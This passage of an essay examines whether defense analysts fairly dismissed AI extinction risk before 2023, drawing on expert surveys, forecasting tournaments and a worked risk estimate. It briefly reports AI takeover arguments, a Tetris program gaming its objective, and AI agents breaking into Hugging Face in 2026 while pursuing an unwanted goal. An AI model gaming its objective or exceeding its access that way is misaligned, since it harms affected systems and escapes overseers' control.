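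Two more surveys followed before 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey of researchers from late 2019. Michael Horowitz, a co-author, had also co-written the CNAS primer for policymakers, so at least one prominent security scholar knew this kind of evidence first-hand. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated most of the 2016 questions and appeared in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT.

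| Survey | When | Who answered | 50 percent chance of human-level AI | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 2040 | 18 percent (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | 2061 | 5 percent (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | 2060 | 2 percent (median) |
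| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 machine-learning authors | 2059 | 5 percent (median), 14 percent (mean) |

The figures on bad outcomes apply only if human-level AI gets built, and they don't show how widely respondents' answers varied. In 2022, 25 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

Grace and colleagues also quoted a short argument by Stuart Russell that is close to Bostrom's. In 2016, 70 percent of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The majority view among machine-learning researchers in 2016 was therefore to put off work on the problem rather than to dismiss it.

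### What forecasters said in 2022

Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and competed for prizes for accuracy and persuasiveness. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

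Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views in months of argument.

The experts were not a random sample either. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about extinction, and about 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, while a fifth of the superforecasters did. The typical AI researcher may well have been less worried than the experts who stayed to the end.

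The superforecasters' results came out in 2023, so analysts can't be blamed for ignoring them earlier. The results are still good evidence of what careful people believed just before ChatGPT. Like security analysts, superforecasters knew about AI mostly from reading. Their low estimate of 0.38 percent, or about one chance in 260, gives some support to an analyst who wasn't persuaded of the danger, but much less to one who called it imaginary.

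### Were long timelines a fair belief?

The best argument for long timelines was that researchers had been wrong before, nearly always by expecting progress too soon. In the 1950s and 1960s, the founders of the field promised human-level machines within a few decades. Starting in 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing program, which was supposed to lead to machines that could see, hear and reason. The program produced some useful computing technology but nothing like a thinking machine. Müller and Bostrom themselves warned that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever they are made.

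Experience had made many AI researchers cautious. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41 percent were "more than 50 years" and 41 percent were "never". In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked Fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said never and about two-thirds said more than 25 years.

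American analysts were also especially likely to hear long estimates. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in North America gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance within 74 years. For those from Asia it was 30 years. An analyst who telephoned a few American professors could honestly have come away with "many decades". (It is a pity that nobody writing about the race with China seems to have made much of the difference. The median for researchers educated in China was 28 years.)

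It was therefore reasonable to believe in long timelines at least until 2020, and defensible after that. But the analysts were wrong to present experts as agreeing when they were divided. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within nine years, by 2025. Readers would not have learned this from the Congressional Research Service's statement that "experts generally agree" it was many decades away. A defense planner told of a 10 percent chance that a rival would have a decisive new weapon in nine years would want to know much more about it.

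The failed AI booms were a reason to distrust late dates for advanced AI as well as early ones, because repeated mistakes about when it would arrive did not establish that it was far off.

### Was almost no attention a fair choice?

Suppose that an analyst in 2017 accepted the median forecast, about 45 years. Several things could still be said for working on something else.

No system had shown the behavior that Bostrom feared except in miniature. A program that pauses a game of Tetris to avoid losing illustrates that behavior, but an official could not brief a general on it as a threat. Security analysts also had little to add on the technical question, because their expertise was in deterrence, alliances, procurement and the Chinese military. If one of them had proposed a new theory of machine goals, skepticism would have been justified. When analysts deferred to computer scientists, many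 well-known ones told them not to worry. Most machine-learning researchers agreed in 2016 that other problems were more valuable to work on for the time being.

These are good reasons for an individual but a weaker defense of a whole field with thousands of staff. The submarine specialist did nothing wrong by writing about submarines, but RAND alone could have spared one or two people for a question that half the AI profession took seriously. The researchers who called Russell's problem "less valuable than other problems" were comparing it with others in their own field, which doesn't mean they thought it worthless. In the same survey, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI.

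The researchers' reassurance was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because many of them had not thought much about the subject. In 2016 a third said they had given little or very little thought to when human-level AI would arrive. A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This doesn't prove that reading about the danger would have worried them, since people who find a worry silly seldom read up on it. But it suggests that researchers could know how to train a neural network without having examined Bostrom's argument.

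Defense analysts had even less excuse than people in other fields for dismissing AI risk as distant. In November 2020 the Navy signed a contract to build the first two Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles. It planned to send the first one on patrol in 2031 and designed each boat to serve for 42 years, so the class should still be at sea in the 2080s. The surveys put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by around 2060, the middle of the class's service life. If analysts could plan for the Russian anti-submarine forces these boats might face in 2060, they could also have spent some time on the AI that might exist by then.

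The field also didn't usually require a danger to be likely before studying it. RAND is best known for studying nuclear war, which everybody hopes will never happen. After the September 11 attacks, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the government should respond to a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. That is a terrible rule for deciding when to use force, but a government in which people could seriously propose it had no general objection to thinking about unlikely disasters.

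The intelligence community even had a suitable tool in superforecasters, who got their name from tournaments that IARPA funded between 2011 and 2015, in a program that Jason Matheny started. Asking them a few questions about AI and human survival would have cost very little.

The failure, then, lay mainly with institutions and their sponsors. To meet the criticism, it would have been enough to have someone steadily follow the research, report the surveys accurately, and work out what a government would want to know if forecast timelines began to shorten. This would have taken only a small effort.

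### A worked example from the 2016 survey

Anyone with Grace and colleagues' survey could have used its figures in 2017 to make a rough estimate of the risk.

1. The chance of human-level AI within 45 years, by 2061, is 50 percent.
2. If human-level AI exists, the median chance that its long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" is 5 percent.
3. Multiplying them gives 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent. That is one chance in 40.

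For the nine years to 2025, the same method gives 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one chance in 200.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The danger is the same whether the machine comes early or late. An early arrival would leave less time to prepare, so it might be more dangerous.
- "Extremely bad" means extinction. The survey offered extinction only as an example, so the chance of extinction alone should be somewhat lower.
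- The typical respondent's answer is the right one to use. Averages would give a higher result, because a minority of respondents were very worried. With the 14 percent mean from 2022, the answer would be 7 percent.
- Machine-learning researchers' guesses about the fate of humanity carry some information.

The result is the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2061 and eventually turns out extremely badly, though the disaster could come after 2061.

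The survey asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people, and their answers give a lower figure. They gave this a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122. That puts the chance within 45 years between 10 and 50 percent, so the result is between 0.5 and 2.5 percent.

Nuclear war is the natural comparison because it is the risk that has occupied security analysts most. In the 2022 tournament, the median nuclear expert put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.55 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.074 percent. Even the bottom of the range for AI, 0.5 percent, is about equal to the nuclear experts' figure and nearly seven times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were the skeptics about AI, but they still thought it was about five times as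 likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the analysts, because extinction isn't the only reason to study nuclear war. It could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity (4 percent against 2.13 percent). An analyst could reasonably have concluded from these figures that nuclear war deserved more study, but they do much less to justify a large literature on nuclear war and almost nothing on AI.

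### Are such numbers too soft to use?

Critics of the surveys think nobody should base policy on guesses like these. When a later survey again produced a 5 percent median, Scientific American criticized it in an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

The critics have plenty of evidence. Questions about "every task" and "every occupation" mean nearly the same thing, yet the forecast dates were 77 years apart. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one group about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked another group about the chance of this happening because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10 percent, although one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was due to chance, or that a more specific story sounds more plausible.

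The most worrying result comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. When people gave the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they gave it as odds, with examples of very unlikely events to guide them, the median was about one in 15 million. Experts with settled views would probably give more consistent answers, and one of the institute's staff thought so too, but nobody had tested this.

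Low response rates are less of a problem than they might seem. About a fifth of the researchers replied in 2016, but the invitation did not mention the subject, so worried researchers had no special reason to open it. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations and country of origin.

The analysts relied on the same kind of evidence that the critics question, since "many decades" was also expert opinion. If researchers' guesses are too unreliable to support a 5 percent risk, they can't support a reassuring date either, and an analyst who rejects both has no basis for setting the question aside. Security policy has always relied on rough estimates. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and no survey method could have improved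 on that.

How reliable an estimate must be also depends on the decision. A government that wanted to close every AI laboratory would need a much more reliable estimate than the one-in-40 figure. A research director deciding whether to fund a single study needs to know only that the risk is not negligible, and would make the same decision even if the estimate were ten times too high.

This reply is only a partial defense of the surveys. If a change of format can change an answer by a factor of several hundred thousand, a conclusion that would survive a tenfold error is still not very secure, and the surveys are too unreliable to rank AI precisely against nuclear war. But some of the evidence doesn't involve probabilities. In 2016, 70 percent of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and they chose their answers from descriptions in words.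 That finding would have been enough to justify a study.

### Was "science fiction" a fair description?

The dismissal was fair as a remark about where most people got the idea of AI extinction risk. An official who said he was not building Skynet was also telling the truth.

The dismissal was not reasonable as a judgment on the argument. If "science fiction" means that there is no real problem, few of the surveyed researchers agreed. Asked about Russell's version of the argument, 11 percent answered "not a real problem" in 2016, and 4 percent did in 2022. JASON dismissed the threat in January 2017, before the 2016 results came out that May. But Müller and Bostrom's survey results had been available for more than two years, and Russell had briefed the group in person.

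Computer scientists were already split over the risk from AI in 1973. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

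Dismissing a danger as science fiction is also a poor argument, as people who study nuclear weapons have particular reason to know. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. Most inventions in novels never become real, so a danger's appearance in fiction is almost no evidence for or against it.

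Of the three things the analysts could be criticized for, the least excusable is treating the argument for AI extinction risk as if it depended on a robot uprising. Anyone could have read the argument in an afternoon and seen that it did not, without foreseeing GPT-3.

### What later progress can and cannot show

Events since 2022 have tested some of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had expected much slower progress in AI. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal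 standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and the experts 8.6 percent.

The errors continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

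This is strong evidence against confident forecasts of slow progress, including the ones that think tanks repeated. It is weaker evidence against the forecast that AGI was decades away, which has not yet been proved false. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert on a forecasting panel still did not expect AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work until 2050, and gave it a 25 percent chance of doing so by 2039. Those answers predate the autumn's mathematical results, and similar forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before.

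Progress is even weaker evidence about extinction, because capability is only one step in Bostrom's argument. A person can believe that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 and be safe, or that it will arrive in 2090 and kill everyone. Researchers seem to have treated timing and safety as separate questions. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 survey and the one reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. The share of respondents who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent.

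The forecasters' accuracy in the tournament is no guide to whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well over all 38 questions, and individual accuracy had no clear connection with how much extinction risk a person saw. The participants who were most and least worried about AI also largely agreed about what would happen in the short run, so a few more years of results may not show which group is more accurate.

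In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk examined it together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Humanity's survival so far does not settle the question either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and both think that nearly all the danger lies after 2030. Both would have predicted with near certainty that humanity would survive until December 2026, so its survival is no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. By the same reasoning, survival since 2017 is no evidence that an analyst who dismissed the danger that year was right to do so.

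Evidence about how AI systems behave can make the extinction claim more or less plausible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 support the claim that capable systems may pursue a goal in ways that nobody wanted. In 2017, that claim rested mostly on games and thought experiments. But people discovered the agents and stopped them. The extinction claim depends on a system that people could not stop, and observations of weaker systems cannot settle whether that would happen.
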